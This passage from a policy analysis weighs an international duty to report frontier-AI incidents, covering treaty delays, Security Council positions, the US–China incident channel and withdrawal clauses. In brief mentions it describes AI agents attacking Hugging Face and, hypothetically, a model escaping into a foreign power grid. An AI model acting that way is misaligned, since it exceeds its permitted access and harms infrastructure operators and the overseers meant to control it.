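| 30 December 1999 | Final rules for companies | 32 |
| 30 March 2000 | Companies' first declarations due | 35 |

The government had sent the first declarations to the OPCW by early May 2000, according to the BIS's *U.S. Submits Information for Chemical Weapons Convention; Inspections Begin this Month* (2000). It had taken almost three years to ask companies for the forms, which they then had three months to complete.

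According to the Arms Control Association, the United States was technically in breach for more than two years. The OPCW moved some of the American inspections it had planned for 1999 to other countries, which resented the extra inspections. When the rules appeared, the Commerce Department said it had the money and staff for far fewer inspections than the OPCW wanted, and it planned to host only one inspection team at a time.

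The system worked once it started, and by February 2006 the BIS had submitted about 7,400 declarations and amendments and hosted 67 inspections. But the delay also gave Congress the chance to add its own limits. The president may refuse any inspection that could threaten national security, although the convention gives no country the right to refuse a challenge inspection. No sample may leave the United States for analysis. Companies need not report mixtures containing less than 10% of a Schedule 2 chemical or less than 80% of a Schedule 3 chemical. Inspectors may not see research data unless the convention requires it.

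Congress could easily copy these clauses into an AI law, where they would do more damage. The ban on exporting samples would become a ban on sending logs abroad. Excluding research data would be worse, because almost everything a developer knows about an unreleased model is research data. A treaty should list the records that national laws may not exclude.

If an AI treaty took effect for the United States on 1 January 2027, the same delay would put the first company reports in December 2029. The delay mattered less for chemical plants, because a plant running in 1996 was probably still there in 2000 and the rules required companies to declare their earlier production. But a warning about a model inside Sudland's power grid would be useless after three years, and the developer may have deleted the logs by then. In the Hugging Face affair, three months passed between the first warning signs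 and OpenAI's full account.

A compute threshold fixed in law could also be out of date before anyone used it, so Congress should let an agency change it.

About half of the delay in the chemical case was spent waiting for Congress. An AI treaty could avoid that by letting a state join only once its reporting law is in force. The treaty would start later, but no government could take credit for joining before its developers had to report. Most of the remaining delay came from officials dividing up the work and writing rules. Congress could put the reporting form and deadlines in the statute and make the duty start on a fixed date, whether or not the agencies had finished.

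### Shorter paths in Europe and China

The EU's AI Act binds companies directly, so member states do not have to pass separate laws for the reporting duty. The Act took more than four years to get from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to the start of the duties on general-purpose models. Amending it can be quicker, since the 2026 postponement of other duties took about eight months from proposal to law. But relaxing rules is usually easier than adding them, and an international instrument would require additions. The Act would have to cover unreleased models clearly, and the Commission, which now has only limited permission to warn foreign governments, would need a duty to do so.

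The EU could join a treaty itself, with the consent of its parliament and member governments. But if the treaty covered national security, which remains each member state's responsibility, all 27 states might also have to ratify it, and that would take as long as the slowest parliament needed.

China could probably act fastest. Under its 2023 Foreign Relations Law, the state carries out binding Chapter VII measures, the foreign ministry announces them, and organisations in China must comply. A Security Council decision could therefore reach DeepSeek or Alibaba without a new statute. The government can also write AI rules quickly. Its regulations on generative AI took effect in August 2023, four months after the first draft. China ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention on the same day as the United States, but had issued its regulations for companies sixteen months earlier.

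China would have difficulty adopting the duty because its laws restrict what information may leave the country. A 2021 data security law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement bodies without official approval, and China's state secrets laws are broad. A Chinese developer that discovered its model inside Sudland's power company would take a serious risk by warning Sudland before the Chinese government agreed. If a treaty gave companies the right to warn victims directly, China would need to write that right into its secrecy laws.

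## Getting governments to agree

The United States opposes binding international rules on AI. It can veto any Security Council order, and a treaty it did not join would not cover the most important developers. Yet in September 2026 it agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents with China, its main rival. The prospects for a reporting duty depend largely on why the United States accepted this channel but rejects binding rules.

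### The Security Council's early meetings on AI

Britain chaired the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI in July 2023. China compared uncontrolled AI to a "runaway horse", and the United States opposed the use of AI for censorship or repression, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. Russia questioned whether the Council should be discussing AI at all.

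In December 2024 the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, chaired another meeting. Britain's deputy ambassador, James Kariuki, praised American leadership on AI governance there, including the first General Assembly resolution on the subject (*AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*). But at a debate on 24 September 2025, the new president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" by international bodies, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. American policy on this question can evidently change with the president, and the next one takes office in January 2029.

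Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI researcher, said in the same debate that countries may not trust each other, so they need technical ways to verify any agreement on AI (transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2025). Three months later, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement on the risks and promise of AI for peace and security, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*. Slovenia's term on the Security Council ended that day, and Denmark and Greece leave at the end of 2026, so France will be the only one of the four on the Council from January 2027.

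### What the Council heard on 23 September 2026

France called the September 2026 meeting and invited four outside speakers. All four wanted better reporting of AI incidents, but they proposed different systems for it. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) gives the fullest account of their proposals.

Bengio, who now co-chairs a UN scientific panel on AI, asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. He also wanted governments to license frontier AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*), which goes much further than requiring disclosure.

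OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for systems to report and classify incidents quickly and accurately. He also proposed secure channels through which governments, technical experts and operators of critical infrastructure could share new vulnerabilities. Through these, Sudland's power company might get a warning directly, without waiting for two foreign ministries to relay it.

Amodei asked for common tests, ways for states to verify each other's commitments, and a notification system for incidents "significant to global security". That high threshold would cover an escaped model in a power grid, but probably not the intrusion into Australia's health statistics portal, which Prime Minister Albanese disclosed in New York the same day.

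Shortly after AI agents attacked his company, Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, suggested making companies share the full record of what their agents did. But the full record of a break-in contains stolen passwords and other people's data, so a treaty would have to restrict who could read it.

The companies' support is useful because governments can no longer say that industry rejects the whole idea. But it is easy for an executive to endorse incident reporting in general. The choice will be harder when a government publishes a draft with deadlines and fines, and the companies' lobbyists have to take a position on it.

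### How the permanent members answered

The table gives each permanent member's stated reasons and probable vote on a resolution like the one sketched earlier. That resolution would order every state to make developers report and to warn other countries in danger. No such draft is before the Council, and the votes are inferences from what governments have said and done.

| Member | Reasons given | Probable vote today |
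|---|---|---|
| France | AI makes knowledge useful for cyber, biological and chemical attacks easier to get | In favour |
| United Kingdom | Governments must be able to see what AI companies are doing | In favour, or an abstention to avoid a break with Washington |
| United States | Each country should regulate for itself, and global rules would hold back a field it leads | Against |
| China | Countries should cooperate across borders and weigh development and security equally | Abstention, or against if the order would expose its laboratories |
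| Russia | States should set controls nationally, and international talks should proceed by consensus | Abstention or against |

France argued that AI falls within the Council's remit because it spreads dual-use expertise, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the moment to the start of the atomic age and said the world must regulate AI as it had the atom, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. He wanted states to write common rules within the UN. This was a strong position, but it fell some way short of proposing an order under Chapter VII.

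In the *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, 2026), Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that governments "must have the visibility to understand and assess what AI companies are doing". He noted that the leading companies had offered this visibility and said both sides should follow through. He proposed global principles and standards but no Security Council decision. He also said Britain's AI Security Institute works "hand in glove" with the United States and the leading laboratories. Leading a campaign for a rule that the United States opposes would put that access at risk, so Britain would probably be more willing to support a French draft than to write its own.

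The present US administration would almost certainly veto a Council order requiring AI developers to report risk information. Kratsios said the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control of superintelligence". "Superintelligence" is the word his government now uses for AI. News' *US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence* (2026) reports that he told the other members that Americans' representatives would regulate for Americans and that "you should do the same for your people". He thought the Council should help countries share good practice and build their own expertise.

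China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. It is hard to know how much this commits China to. As long as an American veto is certain, China can support cooperation in general without having to decide whether DeepSeek should report to foreigners. China did vote for resolution 1540 in 2004, but it required little that China was not already doing.

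Russia's deputy ambassador said that humans must keep control of AI, that each state should set its own controls, and that any dialogue must be inclusive, consensual and between governments (Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the meeting). A rule requiring consensus would give Russia a second veto. On 26 November President Vladimir Putin spoke against "excessive bans" and warned that foreigners could switch off or secretly exploit the software Russia depends on, according to TASS's *President Putin’s key statements at AI Journey conference*. That fear gives Russia a good reason to want warnings about foreign models, and because it has no leading developer, it would receive many more warnings than it sent. If the United States and China agreed on a text, Russia might therefore abstain, perhaps after asking for something in return.

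The Council returned to AI on 24 November, in a debate on resolving conflicts amid rapid technological change. Secretary-General António Guterres asked for common baselines for frontier systems, common ways to evaluate and verify risks, and a multilateral framework with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He also repeated his call for a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons, urging states to start negotiations. In September 2025 he had wanted them to conclude that treaty by 2026. His term ends on 31 December, and his successor will inherit both requests.

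### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington on 24 September, the day after the Council's meeting, and each government then published its own account of what they had agreed. According to the American fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "Super Intelligence (SI)" and "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Mint reported that the Chinese foreign ministry listed the same two items in an eight-point consensus but called the technology artificial intelligence. The ministry said it respected the American wording without adopting it.

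Neither account defines an incident or sets a deadline. Before the summit, the two sides had discussed notifying each other of incidents that reach a national security level, according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN*. If they kept that threshold, the channel will carry few messages and might never carry a worrying test result on an unreleased model. The published terms also give third countries no right to a warning.

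The channel is probably not legally binding, although informal documents can bind states. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that minutes signed by the foreign ministers of Qatar, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia were an international agreement, because they recorded commitments the governments had accepted. The channel is described in two separate summaries with different terms, and Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes the one-page Chinese version as light on detail. Even if a court found a binding promise, it would be a promise to set up a channel, which either government could leave unused.

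Political disputes have interrupted other channels between the United States and China. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In July 2024, China suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American weapons sales to Taiwan. The AI channel came out of a summit that also dealt with tariffs and extended a trade truce by only two months, so a new quarrel over trade could easily interrupt it.

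The two governments scheduled the next round of the AI dialogue for November, when China was to host a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. It is unconfirmed whether that round took place.

Two Cold War agreements offer a model for requiring governments to use the channel. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and risk starting a war. In 1988 they agreed to give at least 24 hours' notice before launching long-range ballistic missiles. Both agreements took effect when the two governments signed them. When Russia suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023, it said it would still send the launch notices.

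An AI version could be almost as short. Each government would have to notify the other within 24 hours of learning that a model from its territory was operating without permission in the other's computer systems, or that someone had stolen the weights of one of its most capable models. A president could probably make that promise without Senate approval, because it concerns what the government itself knows. The United States would still need a statute to make companies such as OpenAI share information with the government.

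### The UN, Chinese and British initiatives

In August 2025, the General Assembly created an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI with 40 experts. The panel assesses evidence but cannot demand it. Days before the Council's September meeting, the panel published a brief on the OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face. The brief gives every country the same analysis, which helps governments that have no experts of their own. But the panel depends on what companies choose to publish, so it could not have written about an incident that OpenAI had kept secret.

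In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the experts for this modest panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The vote suggests that a General Assembly resolution recommending incident reports would pass easily, but that the United States would ignore it.

China's main project is the new World AI Cooperation Organization. Any duty it created would bind only its members, which do not include the United States. The organisation might still help with disclosure if China used it to warn the other members about risks, since many of them use Chinese models. It would also be a natural place for China to publish a reporting form, though a form written without American or European help could compete with the OECD's.

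Britain wants to work through the G20, the group of large economies it will chair in 2027. In September Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a single set of global principles and said Britain expected "full and total visibility" of new frontier models, according to the Otago Daily Times' *UK ready to lead global push on AI standards*. On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office named the plan the Manchester Compact. It would cover human oversight, independent checks, and disclosure of risks and incidents, which makes it the only one of these initiatives to put disclosure near the centre.

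The G20 suits the subject because most countries with a frontier developer belong to it. But it works by consensus and its declarations are not binding, so the compact will probably be soft law. It would be most useful for settling what counts as an incident and what a report should contain. A later treaty could make these terms compulsory, as the Security Council did with airline passenger data.

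In September 2025 a campaign by more than 200 scientists and former leaders, including Bengio, set the most ambitious deadline. It called for an international agreement by the end of 2026 on "red lines", meaning uses and behaviours of AI that no government should allow. With less than four weeks left, governments have concluded no such agreement. Red lines are prohibitions, so they would not by themselves require anyone to report. But enforcing them would require reports, because outsiders can't see whether a developer's unreleased model has crossed one.

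### What governments fear about disclosure

Trump told the General Assembly in September that "we're leading now over China by a lot" and that he meant to keep that lead. A leader in any field has more information to give away and more incidents to report. If American companies caused eight of every ten serious incidents, the United States would send four warnings for each one it received.

An incident report need not reveal how the model was built. Similarly, the launch notices that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to exchange in 1988 give the time and place of a missile launch but not the missile's design. Capability reports are more sensitive, because they show rivals that a capability is possible. Soviet physicists learned from the bombing of Hiroshima that an atomic bomb would work, apart from anything they learned from stolen designs. An agreement between rivals should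 therefore start with incidents and thefts, and developers should report test results only to their own governments until the parties trust each other more.

The United States and China have little of that trust. An American official might reasonably expect China to hide its incidents while studying every American report for weaknesses. But trust matters less for warnings than for most promises. If China reported a flaw in software that runs American power plants, engineers could test the software right away, whatever they thought of China's motives. If China instead said it had had no incidents, the United States could not check the claim without inspectors or sources of its own, and should give it little weight. A pact without verification can therefore deliver useful warnings, but it can't reassure either side that the other isn't hiding incidents.

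The United States and Russia both object on grounds of sovereignty, saying that states should regulate AI at home. A reporting duty fits that view better than a global regulator would, because each state would pass its own law, run its own authority and punish its own companies. All five permanent members have already accepted a similar duty to report nuclear accidents under the 1986 convention, which did not put their reactors under foreign control. Kratsios also told the Council that "you cannot govern technology you do not understand", which is a good argument for requiring companies to tell governments what they know.

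The sovereignty objection is harder to answer for military AI. The nuclear powers kept weapons accidents out of the 1986 convention, and they would want to exclude military AI too. An agreement may be impossible without that exclusion. A drafter could limit it to systems that armed forces run themselves, so that a developer could not avoid reporting just because it had a defence contract.

Countries without developers have the opposite complaint, that others will write the rules without them. According to the Center on International Cooperation, AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements at the General Assembly's 2026 debate, while five speakers mentioned it four years earlier. Guterres said in November that most states have had little say over technologies that will shape their futures. If the United States and China exchanged warnings only with each other, Sudland could be the last to learn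 about a flaw in its own grid.

Small groups are usually defended as faster, which is fair, and they can also protect countries outside the group. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties to a treaty can give a right to states that have not joined it. A pact between the United States and China could give any endangered country a right to a warning, and Australia could benefit without taking part in the negotiations. Countries outside the pact would still want a say in how the system worked, and an annual meeting open to all could give them one.

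### How many states it would take

The twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments are a reasonable starting list of frontier developers, but only three are Chinese. Adding Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Tencent brings the total to 25. The table shows how many of these companies a treaty would cover as each home country joined.

| Countries in the treaty | Companies covered | Share of the 25 |
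|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | 44% |
| and China | 19 | 76% |
| and South Korea | 21 | 84% |
| and the United Arab Emirates | 23 | 92% |
| and Canada | 24 | 96% |
| and France | 25 | 100% |

An agreement between two countries would therefore cover three quarters of the companies, and one among six would cover all of them. Counting companies understates the concentration, because it gives IBM the same weight as OpenAI, and the most capable models come from American and Chinese companies. Computing power is similarly concentrated. A 2025 study by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found that about 75% of the performance of the AI supercomputers it had identified was in the United States and 15% in China, though its data covered only a fraction of the world's total.

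Britain isn't in the table because Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, belongs to an American company. It would still be sensible for the treaty to include Britain. The same goes for any country with very large data centres, since a company could otherwise train its models where the treaty did not apply.

If the treaty can take effect only once the United States and China ratify it, either country could block it. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests required ratification by 44 named states, and thirty years later it is still not in force. The Kyoto Protocol instead required ratification by countries that together accounted for a set share of emissions, which allowed it to take effect without the United States.

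Suppose an AI treaty took effect once its parties were home to at least half of the 25 companies. It could start without China, because the other five countries have 17 of the companies (68%), or without the United States, because the other five have 14 (56%), but not without both. If the threshold were 60%, the treaty could not start without the United States. A drafter who expects the United States to stay out for some years should choose half, and accept that the treaty would begin without OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

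### A universal treaty, a host-state pact or a coalition of customers

| Type of agreement | Who must agree | What it could achieve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal treaty | Most countries, including the United States and China | A right to warnings for every country that joins, under rules all had a chance to shape | Slow, and the United States opposes it |
| Pact of host states | The United States and China, then perhaps four to six others | Fast warnings about nearly all leading models | A quarrel between the two could end it |
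| Coalition using market access | The EU and several other large markets | Reports from foreign companies without their governments' consent | American retaliation, and models that anyone can download |

A universal treaty would have the most legitimacy, but it could take years to negotiate. The UN General Assembly decided in December 2019 to negotiate a convention on cybercrime and adopted it five years later. The convention then needed 40 ratifications to enter into force. On the same timetable, an AI treaty that the General Assembly decided to negotiate in 2027 would be ready for signature around 2032.

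A pact among host states fits what the United States has already accepted. The United States seems to object mainly to an international body with authority over its companies, since it was willing to discuss incidents with China, its closest competitor, when no such body was involved. The most realistic binding agreement for the next two years is therefore a short one between the two countries on notification, with no secretariat or inspectors. Even this is unlikely unless the channel for discussing incidents works well first. The agreement would also cover far less than a full reporting duty, because neither government would promise to collect information from its companies.

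A coalition of countries that buy AI could collect that information without waiting for either government. By the International Monetary Fund's estimates for 2025, the EU, Japan, India, Britain, Brazil, Canada, South Korea and Australia together produce about 35% of world output, compared with 26% for the United States. Output is only a rough guide to how much countries spend on AI, but few developers would willingly give up a market of that size.

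Italy showed in 2023 that one medium-sized market can get an AI developer to change its practices. Its privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. OpenAI restored the service four weeks later, with clearer explanations of how it used personal data and a way for people to object.

The same regulator had less success with DeepSeek in 2025. The Chinese company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Italy restricted the app, but people there could still download and run DeepSeek's models. A ban on sales puts little pressure on a developer that gives its models away, although it can still apply to cloud companies that run them for customers.

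American retaliation is the larger danger. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over a tax on digital services, and Canada dropped the tax within days. A coalition would be safer if its members acted together and asked every developer, foreign or domestic, for the same short report. It could also start without new laws against anyone, by sharing information from the incident reports the EU already receives from American companies. Confidentiality agreements with the EU would give Australia, Japan and other governments a legal way to receive some warnings within a year or two. The agreements would have to include a promise to share, since European law permits sharing but doesn't require it.

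### Leaving the agreement

A government that accepts a reporting duty may regret it as soon as its own company has something embarrassing to report. Most treaties let a state leave after giving notice. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice, and the nuclear notification convention requires a year. Under a three-month clause, Norland could learn in January that Calder's model had escaped, give notice the same week, and be out of the treaty by April, before the final report was due.

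A longer notice period would prevent this, but it could also discourage governments from joining. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer argued in *Exiting Treaties* (2005) that the right to leave makes states more willing to join and to accept demanding duties. That argument is especially relevant here because the United States is reluctant to accept any rule on AI.

The better solution is to let states leave but prevent them from using withdrawal to hide a particular event. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, for example, a state that leaves is still responsible for what it did before its departure took effect. An AI treaty could require a departing state to report every incident that began before its exit date and to make its developers keep the records. A year's notice would then be long enough, and the other parties could use that time to arrange other sources of information.

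The treaty should also deal with suspension, because governments often stop complying without formally leaving. When Russia suspended its participation in the New START nuclear arms treaty in 2023, the United States began withholding some notifications in response. That was a reasonable way to put pressure on Russia, but withholding notifications about AI risks would leave people exposed to a danger their government had not caused. A treaty could let parties respond to a breach by withholding routine declarations while still sending urgent warnings.

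### What a major incident might change

The incidents of 2026 have not produced an AI treaty. Advocates of such a treaty often expect a disaster to produce one quickly, because governments adopted the nuclear notification convention five months after Chernobyl. The American government repeated its opposition two months after the Hugging Face attack became public, at a meeting the victim attended. The known harm was modest, and it would take more than that to change a policy the president has announced in person.

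The response to a larger disaster would depend largely on whose model caused it and who suffered. If an American model shut down American hospitals, Congress would probably first pass a domestic reporting law, which any later treaty would need. If a Chinese model did it, Washington would be more likely to impose sanctions than to seek an agreement. If an American model caused deaths in Asia or Europe, the United States could be in the position China was in in early 2020, with other governments demanding explanations and its own officials afraid to admit fault. The pandemic led to new agreements, but they took years, and two of the governments that mattered most spent the first months blaming each other.

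Chernobyl was different partly because the Soviet Union decided to cooperate after its initial silence. Nobody can arrange that cooperation in advance, but governments can more easily copy the other advantage negotiators had in 1986, a set of voluntary guidelines. If Britain's compact produced an agreed definition of an incident and a reporting form that companies had already used, diplomats could do most of the drafting before a disaster.
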